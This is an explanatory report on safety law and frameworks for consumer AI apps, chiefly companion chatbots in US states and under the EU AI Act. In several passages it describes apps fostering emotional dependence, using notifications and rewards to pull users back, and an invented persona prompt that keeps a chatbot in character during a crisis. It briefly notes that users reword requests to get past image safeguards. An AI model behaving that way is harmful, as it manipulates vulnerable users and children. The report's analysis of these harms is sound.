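# Safety standards and frameworks for consumer AI applications, and how firms implement them

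## What is a consumer AI application, and who answers for its safety?

A consumer AI application is a product that members of the public use directly and whose main function depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) model. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. The category also includes companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, as well as tutoring tools, wellness chatbots and conversational toys. It excludes a bank's fraud detector because customers don't use it themselves.

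Conversational AI has been in homes since the launch of Siri in 2011 and Alexa in 2014. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more companies could build such products. Training a capable model is expensive, but a few companies, the model suppliers, now sell access to theirs, so a small firm can sell a chatbot without training a model. The firm that offers the application to users is the operator, the usual term in American chatbot laws. So when a chatbot harms someone, at least two companies have usually shaped its behavior.

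### The model and the application

A language model takes in text and returns text. The operator supplies nearly everything else that a user encounters. In an invented example, a firm of eight people sells a companion app called Pip, which runs on a large supplier's model. When a user types a message, Pip's software first passes it through an input filter. The software then sends the model the message, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator wrote and the user does not see) and some facts saved from earlier chats. An output filter checks the model's reply, and the app displays it under Pip's name and face. If the user stays away for a day, the app sends a notification.

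| Choice | Who makes it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and default refusals | Supplier | The model gives dangerous answers whatever the app around it |
| Changing or retiring the model | Supplier | Pip's behaviour shifts overnight |
| System prompt and persona | Operator | Pip stays in character when a user is in crisis |
| Memory | Operator | Pip keeps returning to a painful subject, or stores secrets badly |
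| Filters | Operator, often with a supplier's tool | Harmful text gets through, or harmless requests fail |
| Notifications, rewards, prices | Operator | The app pulls a lonely user back at midnight |
| Who may sign up | Operator, within app-store rules | Children reach adult content |

Suppose the supplier has tested its model carefully and found that it reliably offers a helpline number when someone mentions suicide. That result holds for the model under the test conditions. But Pip's system prompt tells the model never to break character and always to keep the conversation going, which works against offering the number. The midnight notification is even further from what the supplier tested. It may be a fixed line that somebody in marketing wrote, which no test of the model would cover.

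Real products have many such features, which an operator could keep even after switching to a different model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five popular companion apps screen by screen. Replika gives its character a room and a diary, which add to the illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters. Linky has slot-machine mini-games.

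A narrow tutoring app with good filters can also be much safer than the bare model inside it. This is why IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, addresses applications built on large language models (LLMs) separately in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA reasons that applications affect citizens more directly than models do. Its method is to test the whole application as a black box first, then parts such as the system prompt and the filters. IMDA also rejects a single baseline for all products, because a medical diagnosis app needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry bot.

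### What can go wrong for users

The plainest harm occurs when someone acts on an application's dangerous advice, such as a wrong dose or encouragement to self-harm. Even a product that is not meant to advise on a subject can cause this harm. The American Psychological Association (2025) warned that people frequently use general chatbots for mental health care, which the chatbots were not designed to provide, and that this can harm users' mental health. EU law calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. An operator that has read its own chat logs will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

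Emotional dependence builds up over weeks, so a tester who looks at one reply at a time will miss it. The best-known lawsuit alleges this kind of gradual dependence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot cultivated a relationship with him while drawing him away from the people around him, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026). OpenAI denies that it caused the harm. It is hard to say how common dependence is. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a US and UK survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt a bond with one, and no age group had a higher rate. However, people may under-report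 attachment, and even a small percentage of a very large user base is a lot of people.

Sexual content reaches minors when an application produces or displays it and nothing effective keeps children out. Rauh and colleagues found character descriptions suggesting incest on Linky's opening screen. They also cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. The survey covered AI companions in general, so it does not show that these teenagers used the erotic apps, but it does show that companion apps cannot be assumed to have only adult users.

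Data exposure is a greater concern here than in most software because people tell these products things they tell nobody else. Replika's sign-up survey, for example, asks about mental health. The operator may store chats carelessly or sell them, and the application may reveal one person's information to another. The American Psychological Association notes that wellness apps are not subject to US health care privacy laws, so users are mistaken if they assume medical confidentiality applies.

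Unfair decisions matter less for a companion like Pip than for an application that grades essays or ranks job applicants. The harm is that some group consistently gets worse results, a pattern no single user can see from one conversation. IMDA recommends no ready-made public test for unfairness, because fairness means something different in each use.

A product can deceive users about what it is or what it does. Linky users receive unprompted messages that could come from people or AI characters. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* describes an app with "therapy chat" in its name whose privacy policy states that the app does not provide medical advice, treatment or crisis intervention. The app's executives do not consider this confusing because the app carries disclaimers.

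The last group of harms affects society at large. The EU's disclosure rules are partly a response to the risks of large-scale manipulation and damage to democratic processes. Others worry about effects on private life, and that people will get so used to an undemanding AI companion that human friendships start to seem like hard work. These effects are hard to attribute to any one operator, and there may be no individual victim to complain.

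Lists of risks differ, and a firm that borrows one will miss the risks it omits. IMDA's kit covers five risks: fabricated or inaccurate output, bias, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to prompts that attackers write to defeat the safeguards. It leaves out emotional dependence, which is reasonable for a customer-service bot but a serious omission for Pip.

### Where the duties come from

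Pip's operator can owe a safety duty under a statute, a standard, a voluntary framework or a contract, and each binds the operator differently.

A statute binds a firm even if the firm doesn't know about it, and a regulator or court can impose penalties. Some statutes, such as the EU's AI Act and several US state laws on companion chatbots, specifically address AI products. Older laws on consumer protection, privacy and product liability also apply. Official guidance has less force than the statute it explains. For example, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's disclosure rules are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

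A standard is a document that experts in a standards body have agreed on. The one that AI firms cite most often, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work rather than how its chatbot behaves. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a corporate customer can make ISO/IEC 42001 certification compulsory for a supplier by writing it into the purchase agreement.

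Frameworks are looser collections of recommended practices, usually without a pass mark, and nobody can fine a firm merely for ignoring one. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IMDA's kit is also a framework, and it leaves each organisation to set its own safety threshold, the test result that the application must reach before release. A framework can still be enforced indirectly, because a firm that falsely advertises that it follows one risks a claim that it deceived its customers.

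Contracts probably affect a small operator's daily work more than any of these. The firm must accept a supplier's usage terms to use its model, and Apple's and Google's app store rules to reach phones. If the firm breaks them, the supplier can cut off access or the store can remove the app. Either could end a one-product business before a regulator could open a case. But suppliers and stores enforce their terms when it suits them, and a user who was harmed is not normally a party to the agreement. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the AI Act also requires companies along the supply chain, in some situations, to settle by contract how they will meet their legal obligations, and the EU's AI Office may publish model clauses for this.

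### Operator, provider, deployer

American chatbot laws mostly use one role, the operator. EU law uses "operator" as an umbrella term for everyone from manufacturer to importer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions of the two most important roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who chats with an AI at home for private reasons is neither a provider nor a deployer.

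The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company that offers a chatbot to consumers under its own name as a provider, even if it charges nothing and has no office in the Union. Pip's operator therefore becomes a provider on the day it launches in Europe, although small firms often assume that the term means the company that trained the model. The supplier remains the provider of the model, and Pip's firm is the provider of the system that contains it, which makes it a "downstream provider" under the Act. The distinction matters because the disclosure rules apply to systems, while the Commission merely encourages model suppliers to build in features that help downstream firms.

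The harder cases involve finished products. Imagine a chain of gyms that licenses a wellness chatbot from its maker:

- If the chain runs the chatbot for its members under the maker's name, it is a deployer.
- If it retrains the chatbot on its own data and relaunches it under the gym's name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The maker stays responsible for the original.
- If it changes nothing but the logo, the answer is less certain. For high-risk systems, the class with the heaviest duties, RTR describes an explicit rule that a firm's own name on the product is enough to make it a provider. For an ordinary chatbot the definition speaks of a firm that developed the system or had it developed, which a mere reseller arguably did not. The Commission's example turns on the name the consumer sees, though, and a cautious firm would plan as a provider.

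One company can hold both roles at once, and will then owe both sets of duties.

### How many applications, and how small are the firms?

The figures usually used to illustrate the growth of companion apps are 16 in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Rauh and colleagues present all three as counts of active apps and credit a 2025 article by Perez. The data come from Appfigures, an app intelligence firm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In 5 Years, Everyone Will Have an AI Companion, Says Mustafa Suleyman* also attributes the 16 and the 337 to Appfigures, and adds a figure of 128 for 2025. If 86 apps had been active in 2024 and 128 more had launched in 2025, the total could not exceed 214, so the figures cannot all be counts of active apps. The smaller figures make more sense as the number of apps launched each year, and 337 as the total active in mid-2025. Comparing 16 with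 337 therefore sets one year's launches against all active apps, which exaggerates the growth.

A more recent Appfigures count found 3,200 new companion apps in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. This count isn't comparable with the figure of 128, most likely because it uses a much broader definition of "companion". In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues searched for apps available on Google Play and listed just over 130.

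Revenue and traffic figures are somewhat more reliable. *State of AI Apps 2026*, an analysis for the data firm Sensor Tower (Ma, 2026), puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the level three years before. That is about 8% of the $1.9 billion that all generative AI apps earned on mobile in the quarter. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, and adds that emotional relationships with general-purpose chatbots are more common than those with dedicated products. ChatGPT's app alone passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), and together with DeepSeek and Google Gemini it accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps early that year. Companion app revenue, by contrast, is spread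 across many emerging firms (Ma, 2026). A rule written for "operators" therefore applies to many little-known companies as well as the few large ones that have most of the users.

A small company here means one in the EU's category of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which covers firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. Small mid-caps, a newer EU category, are larger but have fewer than 750 staff. The typical small company is closer to Pip, which has eight people, a rented model and no safety department. A firm of that size can still have a million users.

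## What do US laws on companion chatbots require?

Congress has not passed a law specifically for companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Twelve states had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each since added a second, stricter law. The duties generally depend on where the users are, so Pip could fall under the laws of all twelve states without having an office in any of them.

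### Which chatbots count

Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is typical. It applies to an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, even if the operator markets it as something other than a friend.

SB 243 exempts three kinds of product. The first is a bot that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The second is a video game character that sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii has some exception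 for business or other narrow uses. These exemptions depend on what the product can do, so an update can end them. For example, a game shopkeeper that only sells potions is exempt, but it probably loses the exemption if the studio connects it to a language model that lets players talk to it about their troubles at school.

It is harder to say whether these laws cover a general assistant with memory. Suppose a user tells an assistant sold for emails and recipes that her mother is ill, and a month later it takes this into account when helping her plan a trip. California's definition probably covers the assistant, because it responds like a person, can meet a social need, and has a memory that lets it sustain something like a relationship. The business exemption doesn't apply, because it covers only bots with no other use. New York's 2025 law is narrower. It covers systems "designed to simulate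 a sustained human or human-like relationship", according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). One trait in its definition is asking emotional questions that the user did not invite. If the assistant never asks about the mother, its operator can reasonably argue that the 2025 law does not apply.

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska largely avoid the problem by covering any bot that simulates human conversation. The law firm Seyfarth describes Colorado's law as aimed at general-purpose services for the public. But broad definitions make the exemptions matter more. Colorado exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", and the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked the state to clarify what that means (FPF, 2026). A chatbot that teaches only fractions presumably qualifies, but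 it is much less clear whether one that teaches the whole school curriculum does.

### What the twelve laws have in common

All twelve laws require operators to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some require a notice at the start, and others require it again during long conversations, such as every three hours in New York. Washington goes furthest by requiring operators to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. An instruction like Pip's, never to break character, could easily violate these rules when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person.

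The twelve laws also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Usually, an operator may not offer the chatbot without one. Some states make operators publish the protocol, and several extend it to violence against others or eating disorders. The operator has to test the application to find out how reliably it detects a crisis.

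When Tobey and colleagues compared the twelve laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's gave operators extra duties toward minors. Operators must generally take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, to avoid manipulative ways of prolonging use, such as points and rewards, and to stop the chatbot from fostering dependence. They must also give parents controls over privacy and screen time. In most states these duties apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

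Several of the laws bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado's law also covers other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. The concern is that users will trust a credential the chatbot does not have.

### Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon

Connecticut uses a different test for minors. An operator may not offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions, which is longer than other states' lists. In other states, an operator whose filter fails once can point to the reasonable measures it took, but in Connecticut those measures help only if they change what the chatbot can foreseeably do. This test is hard for a language model to meet because its replies vary and its users experiment. The test could also discourage operators from testing their chatbots, since an operator's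 own report of a successful attack would be good evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Pip would have particular trouble because the list includes offering mental health services, and comforting a miserable 15-year-old can closely resemble that.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026, requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, so operators can't simply avoid asking. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

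The Colorado Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. The draft clarifies chatbot operators' obligations, including what they must put in an annual report to the state. It also implements a separate law on automated decisions. Seyfarth points out that the attorney general had to write rules for that law, but that rules for the chatbot Act were optional. Even if the state adopts final rules before the end of the year, a small operator will have only a few weeks to act on them.

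Oregon's law differs from other states' in what it requires when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon all require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases, and Oregon also requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what the chatbot does next. An operator could meet most states' rules by displaying the same number again, but in Oregon it needs advice from someone with clinical training. A firm of eight is unlikely to have such a person on staff.

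### California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

SB 243 requires operators to maintain and publish a crisis protocol, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. For users they know to be minors, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Operators must report to the state annually from July 2027. The law's weak point is that the rules for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, and an operator that never asks about age will know of very few.

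SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, replaces the part of SB 243 about minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but exempts chatbots that universities offer only for education and those that employers offer only to staff. Its requirements extend to product design, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

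From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits users under 18 must give them these default settings:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into new ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total chatting time across all the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. Without a linked account the settings stay as they are, so a 17-year-old whose parents never sign up gets two hours a day until turning 18. The daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who has used up the time on Pip can open a competitor's app.

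The memory rule has exceptions. A chatbot may keep information it needs to protect the child's safety, identify the user or apply the user's preferences. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the operator may also store old chats so the teenager can resume them, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to allow full memory by default for this age group, but only if effective controls keep memory from weakening the safeguards. For example, the controls could stop the chatbot from returning to a subject the operator has identified as risky.

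Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or has emotions, expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. The chatbot must not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support or give praise out of proportion to the context. It also must not discourage breaks, suggest that the child needs to come back often, or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Pip's instruction to always keep the conversation going would be hard to defend under these rules. The Act protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so an operator has no good reason to make the chatbot refuse whenever a child mentions trouble at home.

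Adam's Law also extends the crisis protocol. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a parent, if the parent's and child's accounts are linked and notification would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Operators may not sell children's chat data or use personal information from a chat to target ads at them. They must also assess the risks to children before launch, and operators above a certain size must submit to independent audits.

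An operator that excludes children avoids nearly all of these requirements, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method.

Read literally, the Act leaves a gap in protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards them and sets no later date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. SB 243's disclosure and crisis rules for users of all ages continue during the gap.

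### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's 2025 law required only notices and a crisis protocol. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, forbids twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It therefore covers general assistants with or without memory. The Act exempts chatbots for customer service, research and technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

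Some of the twelve features, such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit material or encouraging secrecy, have few defenders. Others are basic parts of a companion app. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is alive or has emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not offer personal opinions, flatter, or ask about feelings unprompted. Nor may it use personal or health information that the user gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Pip is a named character who remembers its friends, so its operator would do better to exclude minors in New York than to adapt Pip for them.

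| For a user under 18 | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Companion chatbots | Almost any conversational generative AI |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for safety | No use of older personal or health information |
| Time limits | One hour a session, two hours a day | None in this Act |
| Push notifications | Off by default | No specific rule |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Prohibited |
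| Parents' say | Can change the default settings | Cannot waive the bans |
| Main start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Critics say operators can't tell what the New York Act forbids. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several categories are broad or undefined. The forum's example is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The Act also covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point". According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, this leaves open whether one unexpected reply violates the Act. Operators in California can at least show what precautions they took. New York's attorney general can issue rules to settle some of these questions,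 but can also use that power to add new features to the list.

The memory ban has a more serious problem, because its wording is fairly clear and the result may be bad. Brinsa relays another of the forum's examples, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar containing peanuts. The Act may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier mention to warn the child. California's exception for safety information would allow the warning, and New York could fix the problem with a similar exception.

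Business groups also object to the Act's breadth. The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, calls the Act the strongest of its kind in the country.

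The business groups overstate the point, because the Act bans certain features and a chatbot can explain algebra without flattery or opinions. But a tutoring app that presents itself as the pupil's own tutor may well imply that it is an authority figure or has a professional relationship with the pupil, and the Act forbids both. Many tutoring products would need to present themselves more plainly.

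### Chatbots that offer therapy

At least eight states have separate laws for chatbots that offer mental health care or claim they can. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first, and Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals or as able to provide professional care. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, but Utah allows mental health chatbots subject to rules on disclosure and users' data.

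These laws can apply to products that the companion laws do not cover, such as an anxiety coach with no persona and no memory. A companion app can fall under both kinds of law if its marketing promises to treat loneliness or depression. If a law's test is what a product claims to do, one line in an app store listing could add a second set of duties, so a small operator should check its advertising as carefully as its system prompt. Adam's Law is stricter for children, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat them, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and is regulated both as a medical device and under federal health privacy law.

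### Finding out who is a child

A rule for minors works only if the operator can tell who is a minor. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but a 13-year-old can lie. Identity documents are more reliable but require the operator to handle sensitive records. The operator can also estimate age from a face scan or from how someone uses the app, but this will misclassify some adults as minors and some minors as adults.

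California mostly leaves age checks to phones and app stores. Under its Digital Age Assurance Act, an app requests a signal giving the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. If Pip can't determine the age that way, Adam's Law refers it to the age rules in another state law. The operator can instead skip the check and treat everyone as a child, but adults would then also have the two-hour daily limit until the operator actually knew they were adults. This is realistic for a homework helper but would probably ruin a companion app. The signal suits a small firm because the firm doesn't have to build an age check or store documents. However, the signal is only as accurate as the information on the device, so a child who inherits a parent's phone may be identified as an adult.

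New York requires more of the operator. The twelve bans apply until an approved method shows that a user is an adult. The operator may accept a user's word about age only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. It must delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep them.

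Privacy groups object that age checks for children end up collecting data about everyone. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation makes this argument about a federal bill in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). He says that even a law that doesn't explicitly require verification pushes services towards using driver's licences, passports and face scans to protect themselves from liability. The argument applies more strongly in New York, where services can offer adults the full product only if they check users' ages.

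New York's rules on deletion and alternative methods reduce the risk, as does California's signal, which gives an operator an age bracket instead of a document. Neither removes it, because adults must still reveal something about themselves before they can talk freely to a chatbot, and some may confide in it because nobody knows who they are.

### Free speech

Tech:NYC objects to New York's Act on constitutional grounds, arguing that the government may not dictate what people, or the products they use, are allowed to say. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has used similar arguments against state laws on minors' use of social media, with mixed results. WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 federal judges lifted an injunction against Georgia's limits on social media accounts for under-16s.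 NetChoice says it will continue to fight that law.

The Georgia decision is a poor guide to the chatbot laws because it concerned a limit on who may hold an account, while a ban on outputs framed as opinions is much closer to regulating content. California's limits on session length and notifications look easier to defend, because they apply whatever the chatbot says. Supporters reply that all these laws govern the design of a product for children, and that a company has no right to make a machine feign love for a 12-year-old. That argument is persuasive for simulated romance but less so for a chatbot's opinion of a novel. Brinsa advises against deciding what to release today on the basis of a possible lawsuit.

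### Conflicting duties and the federal position

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, says the states' requirements conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he cites laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data needed for it. He expects the heaviest costs to fall on smaller businesses, some of which may withdraw from difficult states.

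The chatbot laws conflict over the use of earlier conversations. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation when a user shows repeated signs of crisis, and an operator that wants to notice a pattern over several days must use what the user said earlier. New York forbids using a minor's health information from an earlier session. An operator can obey all four laws by varying the product according to the user's location, but a small firm then has to build and test several versions. Applying the strictest rule everywhere doesn't solve this problem, because New York's law is stricter about using past health information and the other three are stricter about escalation.

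Schruers wants one national standard, which could come through pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia defends the states as places to try different approaches and would leave children's online safety to them.

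As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state chatbot laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's actions is a statute. EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to override state law at all.

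Congress considered several bills on children and chatbots in 2026:

- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors outright. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), and it would let states apply laws that are at least as protective.
- The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June, would require parental controls for chatbots, and states could go further.
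- The CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 August, as Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026) records.

None of the year's federal bills on minors online became law (National Law Review, *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The main pre-emption bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, concerns developers of the largest models, and its original text already preserved state protections for minors. Its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A small operator is therefore unlikely to benefit from delaying compliance in the hope that Congress will override state laws, especially since New York's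 and Colorado's laws are due to start on 1 January.

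## What do the EU and other countries require?

The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI systems of all kinds and sets duties in tiers, according to how much harm a system could do. Pip's operator is a provider under the Act, so it has to work out which tier its product belongs to.

### The four tiers

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. Three of these bans are the most likely to affect consumer products. The first covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, them significant harm. The second covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability, and the third covers recognising emotions in schools and workplaces.

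High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as grading pupils and scoring credit.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets transparency duties for systems that talk to people or generate content. If such a system is high-risk, these duties apply in addition to the high-risk requirements.

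Most AI, such as a typical spam filter, falls into none of these groups, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Providers of these systems must still support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the AI they work with, but the Act doesn't require a particular level of knowledge.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards firms needed were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

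| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including the duty to disclose AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
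| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The Commission wanted the dates for the high-risk rules to depend on when standards became available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. That advice is sensible, although the lack of standards that prompted the delay persists. By October 2026, only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

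A high-risk product already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to its category is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A toy maker could benefit from this exemption for years by selling the same toy. It will help a tutoring app much less, because software changes constantly and the Act does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model alone counts as a significant change.

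### What Article 50 requires

Providers of AI systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* recommends a notice at the start of a chat and a visible icon, or a spoken notice at the start of a phone call. It says no notice is needed on an out-of-office reply, or when an AI only helps a human agent who gives the final answer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that open-source systems are not exempt.

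Pip's operator would do better to show a notice that users are talking to an AI than to argue that anyone who downloads an AI companion already knows this. A notice costs almost nothing, and some users may be children, while others may have been confiding in the same character for a year.

Providers must also mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. For Pip, this covers any voice messages and pictures the character sends and, on a plain reading, its written replies too. Text is the hardest to mark, because paraphrasing can remove a hidden pattern in the wording. A small firm will usually depend on its supplier's marks, and has to check that its app doesn't strip them out when it compresses an image. Standard edits that largely preserve the original's meaning, such as cropping or translation, are exempt. The marking duty now applies to older systems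 too, because their grace period ended on 2 December 2026.

Deployers must also tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and they must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

Article 50 requires far less of a companion app than the American laws do. It doesn't mandate a crisis protocol or reminders to take a break, and it sets no limits on what the character may say to a child.

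### The ban on "nudifier" apps

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Commission's original proposal included neither ban. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament each added their own version in March 2026.

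The ban most obviously applies to apps made to "undress" people in photographs, but it can also apply to an ordinary image tool. A provider breaks it if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

Suppose Pip gets a feature that restyles photos. If users can reliably get a nude picture of a classmate by rewording the request, the operator may well be selling a banned system, even if nobody at the firm intended it. A single result that nobody can repeat would not be enough to make the system banned. The European Union suggests safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. The provider must also correct misuse that people report, even if its filter worked at launch.

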